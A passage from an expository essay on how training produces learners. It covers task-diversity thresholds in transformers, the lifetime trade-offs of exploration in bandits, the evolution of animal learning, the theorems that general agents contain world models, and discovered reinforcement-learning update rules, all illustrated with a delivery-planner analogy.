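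With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the list, nearly perfect on the training tasks and poor on new ones. With more tasks, it moved gradually towards ridge regression. To test whether there was a real boundary, Raventós and colleagues gave the network more training examples without adding any tasks. Below a certain number of tasks, this made the network specialise further in the tasks it had, as one would expect. Above that number, the extra training brought it closer to ridge regression. The change came between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), whether the researchers enlarged the batches or trained for more steps.

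This *task-diversity threshold* depended on the network and its training. For a smaller network, it was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Making the small network wider or deeper raised the threshold, but widening the large one made no difference. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold, but the network's predictions also got worse. The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of measurements doubled, from 8 to 16 and then to 32. That increase is modest compared with the number of tasks needed to cover all the possibilities, which grows exponentially with the number of measurements.

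### A general solver with a lower score

Above the threshold, the network predicted new tasks almost as well as ridge regression and far better than the list, but it did worse than the list on its training tasks. The design objective scored only the training tasks, so the list was the better solver by that objective, and the network had not learned it.

The objective alone therefore does not explain why the network could learn new tasks. When Mikulik and colleagues trained networks to predict coin tosses, they drew a new hidden parameter for each episode, so the solver with the best score was also a general one. Here the tasks came from a fixed, finite list, and the solver with the best score was specialised to that list. Still, something about training transformers with gradient descent led to the more general solver.

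A network that remembers its training tasks imprecisely might do well on new tasks by accident, since a blurred list covers the gaps between its entries. Raventós and colleagues tested this by blurring the list estimator by the amount that gave the best results on new tasks. The transformer still did better than the blurred estimator at moderate numbers of training tasks.

The advantage that the network gave up also shrinks as the list of tasks grows. A longer list covers the possibilities more densely, so the answers based on it become more like those of ridge regression. With a very large number of tasks, the two methods score almost equally on the objective, and even a weak tendency in the designer can determine which one it produces.

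A different kind of designer could have a different threshold, or none. A programmer, or an AI system that writes programs, can write ridge regression in one line after seeing ten tasks, while the list estimator for 32,768 tasks has to store 262,144 numbers. A designer that optimized only for the score would still choose the list every time.

### Running out of room or running out of time

In *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) tested whether limited capacity explains the threshold, using a problem simple enough to analyse mathematically. They attributed the threshold to differences in learning speed instead. The capacity explanation, which is the more obvious one, is that a network stores its tasks for as long as they fit and learns a general method when they don't. The higher thresholds of larger networks seem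 to support it.

A solver might be given a delivery sheet that lists 100 customers and whether each wants parcels at the front or back door. One of the customers appears again below the list without a door, and the solver has to fill it in. It can use a preference memorised from earlier sheets, or find the customer higher up on the same sheet and copy the answer. Only copying works for new customers. In an experiment on this task, the solver was a single-layer transformer and each customer was a random list of 63 numbers. The transformer memorised when the training set had far fewer than 10,000 customers, and copied when it had far more.

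Nguyen and Reddy modelled the network as two parts that add up their votes, one that memorises and one that copies. The strength of copying depends on two numbers: β, how strongly the network attends to the matching entry, and w, how much weight it gives to the label it finds there. Early in training they change according to

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\left(e^{\beta} - c_2 w\right), \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\, w\, e^{\beta}$$

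N is the number of entries on the sheet, and c₂ is a factor between 0 and 1. The important term is c₁, the average probability that the memorising part assigns to the wrong door. Gradient descent strengthens a part of the network only while there is error left to remove. If memorising finishes first, c₁ falls to zero and copying never develops.

The two parts are in effect in a race. Copying takes a time proportional to N to develop, however many customers there are. The time needed to memorise K customers grew roughly as K to the power 0.7 when Nguyen and Reddy measured it. The race is even when the two times are equal, which gives a threshold of

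$$K^* \propto N^{1/0.7} \approx N^{1.43}$$

Doubling the length of the sheet should therefore multiply the threshold by about 2.7. The measured exponent for the actual transformer was 1.41. The memorising part had enough room for every set of customers they tried, up to 50,000, so lack of room could not explain a threshold near 10,000. They do not rule out that explanation for other networks or other data, and their theory implies that a network which cannot finish memorising will eventually learn to copy.

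The race also explains why, in about 250 runs near the threshold, copying usually appeared early or not at all. The time copying takes to develop depends exponentially on the starting value of β, so small random differences between networks lead to large differences in that time.

The theory also predicted that chance imbalances between the doors help the network learn copying. A sheet normally has slightly more of one door than the other, which makes that door a slightly better guess for the last customer and leads the network to start using the labels on the sheet. When the researchers made every sheet contain exactly 50 of each door, far more runs failed to learn copying, and the threshold rose sharply. Whether the designer finds a learner can therefore depend on a detail of the data that has no bearing on variety, as well as on the number of customers.

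### Generalisation that fades

A network that has learned to copy may lose the ability if training continues. Copying leaves so little error that memorising slows almost to a halt, but it doesn't stop. By itself this does no harm, since the network can do both. The loss occurs when weight decay falls more heavily on the copying part than on the memorising part. Nguyen and Reddy approximate the quantity that training then minimises as

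$$\mathcal{L} \approx c_3\, e^{-w} + \frac{\lambda w^2}{2}$$

where λ is the strength of the penalty on w, and c₃ measures the error that memory alone would leave. The best value of w satisfies $w e^{w} = c_3/\lambda$. If c₃ is a thousand times λ, the best w is about 5.2. When memorising has reduced c₃ to the size of λ it is 0.57, and when c₃ is a hundredth of λ it is 0.01. Copying has become an expense that no longer improves the predictions, so gradient descent removes it.

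Weight decay helped generality in the regression experiments but destroyed it here, depending on which part of the network it weakened most. The finished solver's generality also depends on when training stops. A company that found its planner could learn new cities halfway through training would still have to test the final version.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found the same changes in three settings: regression, a version of the copying problem, and guessing the mix of coloured balls in an urn. In each, the transformer's behaviour was mostly a blend of a memorising predictor, which knows the list of training tasks, and a generalising one, which knows only the distribution they came from. They propose that training weighs accuracy against simplicity. After N training steps on D tasks, the log-odds in favour of the memorising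 predictor are

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^{\beta}$$

ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's error is on the training tasks, and the last term penalises its greater complexity. They estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs, and fitted α, β and γ to the network's behaviour (this β is unrelated to attention). When η is zero, the blend weights the two predictors equally.

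Early in training the complexity penalty dominates, so the network tends to use the simpler general method. Evidence for the memorising predictor then accumulates and may outweigh the penalty. Adding tasks delays this because a longer list is more complex and has a smaller advantage in accuracy. If α were 0.5, halving that advantage would quadruple the time until the network switched to memorising. Wider networks had a lower complexity penalty and memorised more, which fits the higher thresholds that Raventós and colleagues found when they enlarged their small network.

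With only three fitted numbers for each set of 11 training runs, the formula accounted for about 97% of the variation in the network's regression predictions. Its weakest part is the measure of complexity. The size of a compressed program may be a poor guide to how hard the same computation is for a transformer. In three of the classification conditions, the researchers had to multiply the estimated code size of the generalising predictor by five to get a good fit. The results are therefore better evidence that a trade-off of this general form exists than evidence of what "simple" means for a network.

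Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute the claim that extra training above the threshold only makes a network more general. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the network got closer to the generalising predictor throughout training, but it approached the memorising predictor faster. They think it would probably turn towards memorising after enough training, though this might take a very long time. Their findings don't contradict the earlier measurements, including runs of two million steps in which the threshold did not move, but they weaken the idea that a network above the threshold will stay general however long training lasts.

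*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), by Gibson, Cui and Reddy, suggests that speed and room both matter, at different thresholds. The network had to continue a sequence of symbols in which the probabilities of the next symbol depend on the current one, much as a van's next district depends on where it is now. Each of K sources had its own table of probabilities. When K was below a first threshold, the network memorised the tables and used the sequence to identify its source. Above that threshold, it learned to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself. Gibson and colleagues attribute this change to a race like the one in the copying problem.

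Just above the first threshold, the general method was temporary. It lasted longer with more sources, and its duration grew roughly as

$$\frac{1}{(K_2^* - K)^2}$$

so that halving the distance to a second threshold, K₂\*, quadrupled it. Above K₂\* the network appears to be unable to store and retrieve the tables reliably, and Gibson and colleagues hypothesise that it then stays general indefinitely. No finite run can confirm "indefinitely", but the steep growth is what one would expect if there were such a limit. Speed would then decide whether a general method appears at all, and room whether it lasts.

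They also traced the connections the network used and found separate circuits for the two methods, which supports Nguyen and Reddy's assumption that memorising and generalising are largely independent. The general circuit finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and pools the symbols that followed them. It improves as the sequence gets longer, so it learns in the sense used by Kirsch and colleagues, but it does not compare candidate answers against an objective. Training on many tasks therefore produced run-time learning here, but not a mesa-optimizer.

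### Which tasks, and how many

All these experiments varied the number of tasks and mostly tested the network on new tasks of the same kind. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when the new tasks vary in different ways from the training tasks. For example, the training cities might differ mainly in how much traffic delays the vans and only slightly in how much rain does, while the company's new cities differ mainly in the effect of rain.

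Letey and colleagues derived an exact formula for the error of a simplified transformer on regression tasks, in the limit of very many measurements. They use a covariance matrix to describe how tasks vary. It records how much each of the city's numbers differs between cities and which of them rise and fall together. Part of the error depends on how well the matrix for the new tasks matches what the transformer could learn about the matrix for the training tasks. Adding training tasks steadily reduces the error when the two match well, but when they match badly it can raise the error, either from the start or after an initial drop.

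The formula assumes a network without the non-linear steps of a real transformer, so the researchers also trained an ordinary two-layer transformer on similar tasks. The rank correlation between their measure of mismatch and the transformer's errors on different test sets was 0.99, compared with 0.39 to 0.98 for simpler measures. The tasks were still regression, so the test doesn't show whether the result extends to other kinds of problems.

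Another of their results contradicts the advice to train on exactly the conditions of use. When only a few training tasks are available, a network can adapt better to new tasks if the training tasks vary in fewer ways than the new ones do, because it learns the most important differences well instead of learning all of them weakly. If the designer narrows the training too far, the network can't handle the rest of the variation, and the benefit weakens once there are enough training tasks.

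### From small experiments to large systems

The thresholds don't transfer to other settings. They ranged from a few thousand to tens of thousands of tasks, depending on the size of the network, the number of examples in a series, the penalties on the weights and the problem. For language models, Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a large collection of text into tasks or measure their diversity. A million web pages might contain a few hundred tasks or many millions, depending on what counts as a task.

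The new tasks in these experiments were also new only in a limited sense, since none of the networks learned a different kind of problem from the one it had trained on. In the regression problem, each new task was drawn from the same distribution as the training tasks. The network trained on digits went further by learning to sort clothing, but it was still sorting images of a fixed size into ten groups from about a hundred examples. Ordinary learning algorithms often process millions of examples, which Kirsch and colleagues say was still difficult for networks like theirs.

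Raventós and colleagues trained a network on a fixed, finite set of tasks. A solver specialized to those tasks would have done better on the training objective, but the resulting network could still learn tasks outside the set. This one case refutes the claim that a fixed list of tasks always produces a solver confined to that list. It does not show how often this happens in larger systems or with design processes other than gradient descent.

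The explanations are harder to extend than the examples. Nguyen and Reddy note that a large model may contain many competing circuits, and that realistic tasks may have no clear line between memorising and generalising. A model that has read thousands of accounts of delivery routes and then plans one in a new city may be doing some of each. The experimenters could tell the two apart only because they knew exactly which tasks the network had seen.

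## Long deployment

The networks that learned to sort scrambled digits saw only 100 images from each task. A solver that needed a thousand images before it improved would have scored no better in that test than one that could not learn. Longer deployment should make learning more valuable, because a solver has more time to use what it has learned. The task itself can also be longer, which places different demands on the solver.

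A solver's *lifetime* is the number of steps for which it works on one instance before someone resets or replaces it. A task's *goal depth* is the number of sub-goals that a solver must achieve to complete it. A courier planner with a long lifetime might spend ten years choosing between two roads to the airport. Each choice is trivial, but the planner makes thousands of them, so a discovery in the first week can be useful for years. Another planner might organise a single delivery abroad, a task with a large goal depth. It has to get many steps right in a row: hire a lorry, load it in the right order, catch a ferry, clear customs and find the customer. Nobody uses this planner again, so it has little use for what it learned after the delivery.

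A lifetime can be much shorter than a deployment. If the company wipes the airport planner's memory every night, ten years of use consist of about 3,650 one-day lifetimes.

### When a trial pays for itself

Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, worked out how lifetime affects the value of learning in a two-armed bandit. One arm always gives a reward of 0. The other arm's average reward, μ, comes from a normal distribution with mean −1 and spread *s*, and stays the same for the whole lifetime. For example, the first arm could be a motorway and the second an untested back road that saves an average of μ minutes per trip. The back road is usually slower, by a minute on average across cities.

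In the simplest case, every trip along the back road saves exactly μ minutes, so a single trip reveals its value. That trip costs a minute on average. If the back road turns out to be slower, the planner returns to the motorway and loses nothing more. If it is faster, the planner saves μ minutes on each of the T − 1 trips that remain. Testing the back road therefore pays if

$$(T-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\max(\mu, 0)] > 1, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\max(\mu,0)] = s\,\varphi(1/s) - \Phi(-1/s)$$

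where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ(−1/s) is the probability that the back road is faster.

| Spread (s) | Chance that the back road is faster | Expected saving per later trip (minutes) | Shortest lifetime at which testing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 2.3% | 0.004 | 237 trips |
| **1** | 15.9% | 0.083 | 14 trips |
| **2** | 30.9% | 0.396 | 4 trips |

The required lifetime changes so much because a larger spread increases both the chance that the back road is faster and the average time it saves when it is. With s = 0.5, a back road that turns out to be faster saves only about 11 seconds per trip on average. A planner that will make 100 trips should test the back road if s is 1, for an expected gain of about 7 minutes, but not if s is 0.5.

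Real journey times also vary from trip to trip. Let σ be the spread of this noise. After *n* test trips, the planner's best estimate of μ lies somewhere between the average it has observed and its initial expectation of −1. The noisier the trips, the closer the estimate stays to −1, and the less often it gives the planner a reason to switch. Across cities, the estimates have a spread of

$$s_n = s\sqrt{\frac{n s^2}{n s^2 + \sigma^2}}$$

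and the expected saving per later trip follows from the earlier formula with $s_n$ in place of *s*. The planner now has to weigh the cost of *n* test trips against the value of a better choice on the other T − n.

With s = 1, testing becomes worthwhile at a lifetime of 14 trips if there is no noise, 41 trips if σ is 1, and 164 trips if σ is 2. When σ is 2, the best number of test trips jumps from zero for a lifetime of 163 trips to four for a lifetime of 164, because one or two noisy test trips rarely change the planner's decision and so are usually wasted. The calculation follows Lange and Sprekeler in fixing the number of tests beforehand. A planner that could stop testing after a very bad first trip would benefit from testing at somewhat shorter lifetimes.

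A solver may thus do better without learning for either of two reasons. The instances may vary so little that the usual action is nearly always right, or they may vary so much that learning would be very valuable but would take up too much of the solver's lifetime. Lange and Sprekeler conclude that designers should hard-code behaviour that always works or would take too long to learn. The best available solver for a highly varied set of instances may therefore be one that never adapts.

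### Networks near the boundary

Lange and Sprekeler trained recurrent networks on bandits with many combinations of *s* and σ to test whether training would produce the best strategy. Each network received its last action, its last reward and a clock. They then tested the networks on bandits where the uncertain arm was always worse, and counted how often each network pulled it. The results matched the theory well. Some networks explored and then settled on an arm, while others always chose the safe arm, and the boundary between the two moved as predicted when the lifetime changed.

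They also trained 1,000 networks, differing only in their starting conditions, on a bandit with a lifetime of 100 pulls. Its settings were close to the boundary, on the side where exploring gave the better expected score. Some networks explored, but many never pulled the uncertain arm. When the researchers moved the settings away from the boundary, all 1,000 networks learned much the same strategy.

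The back road example shows how a network could get stuck. With a spread of 1, noise of 2 and a lifetime of 164 trips, one test trip loses 0.68 of a minute on average compared with no tests. Two lose 0.42, three lose 0.10, and four gain 0.02. If a designer started with a solver that never tests and improved it in small steps, the first step toward testing would lower the solver's score. This is a small version of the obstacle that Hubinger and colleagues described for search, where part of a procedure may bring no benefit until the rest is in place.

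Lange and Sprekeler then used a maze of 36 squares with three invisible rewards. The smallest reward was always in the same place. The medium one could be in any of 5 places and the largest in any of 11, but neither moved during a network's lifetime. After finding a reward, the network returned to the starting corner and could go back for more. Networks trained with short lifetimes walked to the small reward over and over. With longer lifetimes, networks learned to look for the medium reward, and with still longer ones they searched for the largest. Some switched to the small reward near the end of their lifetime, when they no longer had time to reach the better one.

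When the researchers tested the networks with lifetimes different from those in training, performance per step fell as the mismatch grew. Networks trained for short lifetimes kept collecting the small reward even when they had plenty of time to search. Long deployment therefore does not by itself favour a learner. The designer also has to score candidates over a long lifetime, or at least give enough weight to how well they do at the end. A company that picks its planner after a one-week trial may get one that never tests the back road, even if the company uses it for years.

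As with the deliveries in snow, conditions also have to last long enough for adapting to be worthwhile. Lange and Sprekeler suspect that in a changing environment, how long conditions last would play much the same role as the lifetime does in their setting. Suppose that roadworks give the back road a new, independent value of μ after every ten trips. With s = 1 and no noise, a test adds one minute on average and saves an average of 0.75 of a minute over the next nine trips, so testing is never worthwhile, however long the planner remains in use.

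### Why animals learn

Biologists have studied the same problem in evolution, where natural selection takes the place of the designer. Theorists have long proposed that learning is an adaptation to environmental change (Dunlap and Stephens, 2016, *Reliability, uncertainty, and costs in the evolution of animal learning*). But change alone does not make learning useful. Learning was useless in the depot where someone tossed a coin before every van, even though conditions there changed constantly.

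David Stephens proposed a more precise condition in 1991. According to the summary in *On the Evolution of Learning* (Bergman and Feldman, 1994), learning has an advantage when events change between generations but are regular within one. If the same berries are poisonous in every generation, selection can produce an inborn dislike of them. If the poisonous berries change from day to day, an animal that got sick yesterday has learned nothing useful about what to eat today. Learning helps when the same berries are poisonous throughout one animal's life but perhaps not its offspring's. The bandit meets both parts of the condition, since *s* measures how much the back road varies between lifetimes and μ is constant within each one.

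An animal's experience must also be reliable enough to act on. Eliassen (2009) points out that acquiring information is valuable only if it changes behaviour in a way that improves fitness. Suppose gate A is open on 80% of days, and drivers' reports about it are right 70% of the time. If one driver reports that A is locked, the probability that it is open falls to 63%, so the planner should still use A. If a second driver independently agrees, the probability falls to 42% and the planner should switch to B. A single report is worthless on its own because it could not change the decision. Less reliable experience therefore lengthens the lifetime that a learner needs, just as more noise does in the bandit.

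Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, observed that there were few hard facts about how learning evolves, despite extensive research on how it works. In experiments described in the review *Origins of Knowledge*, they bred fruit flies under controlled conditions for dozens of generations, pairing an unpleasant taste with a colour or a smell. The results supported the hypothesis that a species' learning abilities depend on how reliable such associations were during its evolution.

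Breeding experiments are valuable here because researchers who compare living species instead have to guess what conditions their ancestors faced (Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo, 2019, *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*). Dunlap and colleagues report a consensus that the predictability and timescale of change are crucial, but add that "change" means quite different things in different models.

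Evolved learning can also be narrow. *Origins of Knowledge* mentions classic experiments in which rats easily learned to associate tastes with sickness, and sights and sounds with electric shocks, but found other pairings harder to learn. Natural selection had apparently produced animals that learn some things much more easily than others.

### Tasks with more steps

The planner for the foreign delivery has a different problem: small mistakes add up over a long task. If each of 100 steps succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds only 37% of the time. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that a solver that does well on a wide range of such tasks must encode an accurate model of its environment.

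In this framework, the environment has finitely many states, and the solver can see the current one. An action leads to each possible next state with some fixed probability, and the solver can eventually reach any state from any other. A *world model* is an estimate of all these probabilities. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the port, then board the next ferry", or several such sequences, any one of which would do. The solver has a maximum failure rate δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

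Goal depth is the number of sub-goals, not the number of actions. A thousand-mile drive has a depth of 1 if the only goal is to reach the destination eventually.

Suppose a solver has failure rate δ on all goals up to depth D. For any outcome of any action, let P be its true probability. Richens and colleagues show that the solver's choices determine an estimate P̂ with

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(D-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

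If a van that takes the bridge arrives on time with probability 0.8, the largest possible error in the estimate is as follows.

| Maximum goal depth | Failure rate 10% | Failure rate 90% |
|---|---|---|
| **11** | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| **101** | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| **1,001** | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The last column describes a solver that may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible one. If it does at least that well on goals of depth 1,001, it must still encode the probability fairly accurately. The bound is much less informative about rare events. For an outcome with a probability of 0.001, a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 10%, the error can be nearly five times the probability itself, so the solver may encode a probability of zero.

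### The either-or goals

The proof recovers the probabilities by giving the solver a choice between two incompatible goals. An experimenter might tell the planner to do one of the following:

- send the van out by gate A, then have it cross the bridge ten times and arrive on time *at most k* times
- send the van out by gate B, then have it cross the bridge ten times and arrive on time *more than k* times

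The planner can't influence how many crossings are on time, so its choice of gate is a bet on the outcome. If each crossing is on time with probability 0.8, the chance of at most seven on-time crossings is 32%, and the chance of at most eight is 62%. A perfect planner therefore chooses gate B when k is 7 and gate A when k is 8. The experimenter raises k from zero, sees the choice change at 8, and estimates the probability as 8/10.

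A planner with a failure rate of 50% might still choose gate B when k is 8, because the chance of more than eight on-time arrivals is 38%, which is over half the 62% chance of eight or fewer. It could not choose B when k is 9, so the estimate would be 0.8 or 0.9. The error bound shrinks as goals get deeper because more crossings narrow the error, and each crossing adds two sub-goals, one for setting out and one for the outcome. The choice of gate adds another, so ten crossings have a depth of 21.

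The method resembles the one Richens and Everitt used to recover causal facts from a planner's predictions. But like Nayebi's bets, it may not reveal which of two simultaneous events causes the other.

Shallow goals do not require a world model. Richens and colleagues prove that if every goal must be met immediately after the solver's first action, even a perfect solver may reveal nothing about the probabilities, because it only has to pick the best action. If both gates give a van the same chance of arriving on time, for example, either choice is optimal whether that chance is 10% or 90%. The either-or goals, by contrast, require the solver to compare a probability with a definite number.

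Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They gave each solver between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience and recovered a model from its choices. With goals up to depth 600, the average error was 0.155 for the least experienced solvers and 0.031 for the most experienced. Every solver failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply, but the method still worked because average performance was good. The solvers already planned with an explicit model, which the method did not have access to. The experiment therefore shows that a model can be recovered from a solver's choices, but it does not test whether a solver built without a model would acquire one.

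### Random choices and hidden states

The argument also applies to a solver that chooses at random, provided its failure rate is below one half, even though its choices need not change cleanly from one gate to the other. Cifuentes (2026) proves this in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

A planner that tosses a coin to choose between the two gates wins half the time, whatever the probability of an on-time arrival. That is at least half the best possible chance of winning, so its failure rate on these goals is at most 50%, even though it knows nothing about the bridge. To do better on every bet, a planner has to favour the likelier outcome when the difference in probability is large. With a failure rate of 20%, it must favour any outcome whose probability is above 62.5%. The experimenter can then locate the change approximately, though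 less precisely than with a planner that does not randomise. For a probability of 0.8, a failure rate of 10% and 50 crossings, the largest possible error is about 0.10 instead of 0.06.

Cifuentes also found simpler goals that give a smaller error. Each offers only two sequences, such as "one late arrival" or "*r* on-time arrivals in a row". If the on-time probability is 0.8, one late arrival has a 20% chance, seven on-time arrivals in a row have a 21% chance, and eight have a 17% chance. A perfect planner therefore prefers the run of on-time arrivals when *r* is 7 and the late arrival when *r* is 8. Those two choices place the probability between 0.797 and 0.812. A solver's choices can thus reveal an accurate model even if the solver can't handle every complicated goal of a given depth.

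More surprisingly, the result holds even when the solver sees only part of the environment's state, or none of it. The framework has no deadline, so a van that wanders at random will eventually reach the bridge, and the solver needs its knowledge only for the initial bet. Cifuentes admits that this is odd, since a solver could achieve a goal without being able to tell that it had. The result also depends on stating goals in terms of the real state. If goals were about what the solver observes, a solver that always observed the same thing would not need to know the probabilities. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

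### Knowing and learning

The solver that observes nothing useful shows how little these theorems imply about learning during use. It cannot learn about the bridge, so if it bets well, its designer must have built the knowledge in. Even a solver that sees its whole environment has to choose a gate before the first crossing, so a requirement to succeed from the first action favours prior knowledge. A long period of practice leaves room for learning. Given a month of practice beforehand, a planner that started with no knowledge of the bridge could watch the vans, estimate the probability and then bet well.

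Richens and colleagues also assume that the probabilities never change, so a designer with enough data could do all the learning in advance and store the answers in a table, as with Richens and Everitt's theorem. For the ten-crossing goals, the table needs only one entry for each value of k.

A solver that must handle every goal up to a large depth cannot practically rely on a table of stored answers. Cifuentes calculates that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so a solver of feasible size would have to compute many of its answers. Deep and varied goals therefore favor solvers that search at run time, but Richens and colleagues stress that their theorem does not prove that a solver uses its model to plan.

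A solver must do some learning during use when its designers cannot obtain an accurate model in advance. Richens and colleagues expect this in complex, open environments, where a solver has no guarantee of success on long tasks. The solver can learn only as fast as it can interact with its surroundings. For example, a delivery with one ferry crossing gives the planner only one chance to see how ferries work.

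### Redesign instead of learning

A company can also deal with a changing city by regularly replacing its planner. Each planner stays fixed while in use, and the designer uses the latest records to produce the next one. Evolution does something similar with each generation, which is why Stephens' condition is about unpredictable changes between generations.

How well this works depends on the cost of a redesign. Suppose that the roads change once every G days on average, and that each change costs *c* per day until the planner takes account of it. If the company pays C for a new planner every R days, a change waits R/2 days on average before the next redesign, so the daily cost is

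$$\frac{C}{R} + \frac{cR}{2G}, \qquad \text{which is lowest at } R^* = \sqrt{\frac{2CG}{c}}$$

With a change every 100 days, a loss of 50 a day and a redesign cost of 400, the best interval is 40 days and the total cost is 20 a day. A planner that learned of each change and adjusted within three days would lose only 1.5 a day, apart from the cost of building and running it. If an automated designer cut the redesign cost to 4, the company would replace the planner every four days at a total cost of 2 a day. Cheap redesign can therefore remove most of the advantage of learning during use, at least when changes are days or weeks apart. It also gives people regular chances to check the planner, which matters for safety.

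Redesign can do better than individual learning, because a designer can pool experience. In the back-road example with s = 0.5, the benefit of a test outweighs its expected loss only after 237 trips. Ten planners that each make 24 trips before the roads change should therefore stay on the motorway. But if they all serve the same city, a designer can order one test trip and use the result for the other 239, which makes the test just worthwhile.

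The designer does have to order that test. A fixed planner that always takes the motorway produces no records about the back road, so its records could never show that the back road had become faster. Regular redesign replaces learning only if the company also collects the data that a learner would have gathered itself.

When changes arrive faster than new versions, the current planner must already have a suitable response or be able to find one while it works. In the two-gate depot, the locked gate changes every morning and the second van leaves soon after the first, so no practical redesign schedule would help. Similarly, if the ferry is cancelled halfway through a foreign delivery, next month's version will come too late.

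## Open-ended problem classes and the design of algorithms

An *open-ended problem class* is one that nobody can list in advance and that keeps producing new kinds of instance. For example, a delivery company might start with parcels and vans, then take on chilled medicines, cargo bikes and a city that bans vans before noon. If its delivery planner stays in use long enough, it will have to handle kinds of delivery that did not exist when its designer tested it.

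A class can be enormous without being open-ended. The courier with 50 addresses faces 2⁵⁰ possible sets of deliveries, but all of them are stops at the same 50 doors. Even an infinite class can be closed. There are infinitely many pairs of numbers to add, but the method children learn works for every pair. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) define open-endedness as being both novel and learnable to an observer. Coin tosses are not learnable, because the observer never gets better at predicting them. New kinds of delivery are both novel and learnable, since each is unfamiliar at first but a person or a planner can learn to handle it.

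The number of tasks in a class is a poor guide to its variety. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, present DiscoGen, a program that generates tasks in which an AI agent must design part of a machine-learning method. A domain with *d* datasets, *m* replaceable parts and *b* versions of the code yields

$$N = 6b\,(2^m - 1)\,(3^d - 2^{d+1} + 1)$$

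tasks. The term 3ᵈ arises because each dataset can serve for design, for testing or not at all, so one more dataset nearly triples the count. The total is about 99 billion tasks, but they come from only 14 domains, and 98% of them belong to a single domain, in which several agents learn together. Goldie and colleagues recommend balancing the sample across domains for this reason. The class stays closed until someone writes a fifteenth domain.

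### What a sample can reward

The designer of a solver for an open-ended class can test it only on the kinds of instance available so far. Two solvers that do equally well on those kinds get the same score, however much they differ on the next one. A portfolio of specialists can therefore get the top score if it can tell the kinds apart. If the designer ends up with something more general, the score alone cannot be the reason. The solver may be too small to hold all the specialists, or the designer may favour simple solutions, as gradient descent did above the task-diversity threshold. If new kinds shared no structure with old ones, the no-free-lunch theorem implies that testing on the old kinds could not help the designer choose a solver for the new ones.

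A careful designer holds some kinds of instance back for a final test, but these are a sample too. Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimated the chance that the next instance belongs to an unseen kind as the share of instances so far whose kind has appeared only once. If 30 of the company's last 1,000 jobs were each the only one of their kind, there is about a 3% chance that the next job will be of a new kind. This estimate assumes a fixed distribution, which an open-ended class does not guarantee.

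The designer can also redefine an instance as a whole learning problem and score solvers on their performance after learning. Even a small sample of instances then rewards learning directly.

### Finding a rule for learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns from the rewards it receives. A neural network chooses the actions, and an *update rule* changes the network's weights based on the results. Researchers have usually written these rules by hand. One well-known rule, DQN, trains the network to estimate how much future reward each action will bring. After each action, it moves the estimate for that action towards the reward received plus its estimate of the reward still to come.

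Oh et al. (2025), at Google DeepMind, used a designer to find the update rule instead. Their method, DiscoRL, represents the rule as a second neural network, the *meta-network*, which takes in an agent's actions, rewards and predictions and outputs targets for the agent's behaviour and predictions. The agent then updates its weights to bring its behaviour and predictions closer to these targets. Some of the predictions have no meaning fixed in advance, so the designer can discover quantities that no researcher thought of.

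The meta-network starts with random weights, and at first it teaches the agents nothing useful. Many agents, each in its own environment, learn with the same meta-network. The designer measures how well they perform after their updates and calculates how a small change to the meta-network would have improved the result. It makes that change and repeats the process. From time to time it replaces an agent with a fresh one, so that the rule has to work for beginners as well as for experienced agents. Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design*, write the objective for methods of this kind in a form equivalent to

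$$\max_{\eta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta_0}\big[V_{\phi}(\theta_N)\big], \qquad \theta_{t+1} = F_{\eta}(\theta_t, \text{experience}_t)$$

where V is the expected score, η stands for the weights of the rule F, φ is an environment, θ₀ is a new agent's starting weights, and θ_N is its weights after a lifetime of N updates. The solver here is the update rule, and an instance is an entire game that a new agent has to learn.

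Oh and colleagues first ran this process on 57 Atari games, which produced a rule called Disco57. They then added ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of tasks in three-dimensional scenes. Running the process on all 103 environments produced Disco103. They tested both rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which they had not used during discovery. They report that performance rose with the number, diversity and complexity of the training environments, and with the total amount of experience.

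The step from Disco57 to Disco103 changes several of these factors together. The 46 added environments are harder than the Atari games and different in kind, and total experience may grow as well. Gaspard (2026) calculates in *GREMLIN* that Disco57 needed about 600 million steps per game to reach its best version, or 34.2 billion in all. At the same rate, 103 environments would take about 62 billion. The comparison therefore supports using a training set that is both broader and harder, but it cannot show how much of the gain came from the number of environments alone.

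Gaspard also tested Disco103 on a small scale. For each of six games, five new agents with small networks trained for 4 million steps, whereas agents in DiscoRL's discovery process trained for 20 to 200 million. The table gives the average final scores, where higher is better. The third column is for a rule that Gaspard discovered with DiscoRL's procedure on 16 artificial games.

| Game | Rule with random weights | Rule from 16 artificial games | Disco103 | DQN |
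|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Acrobot** | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
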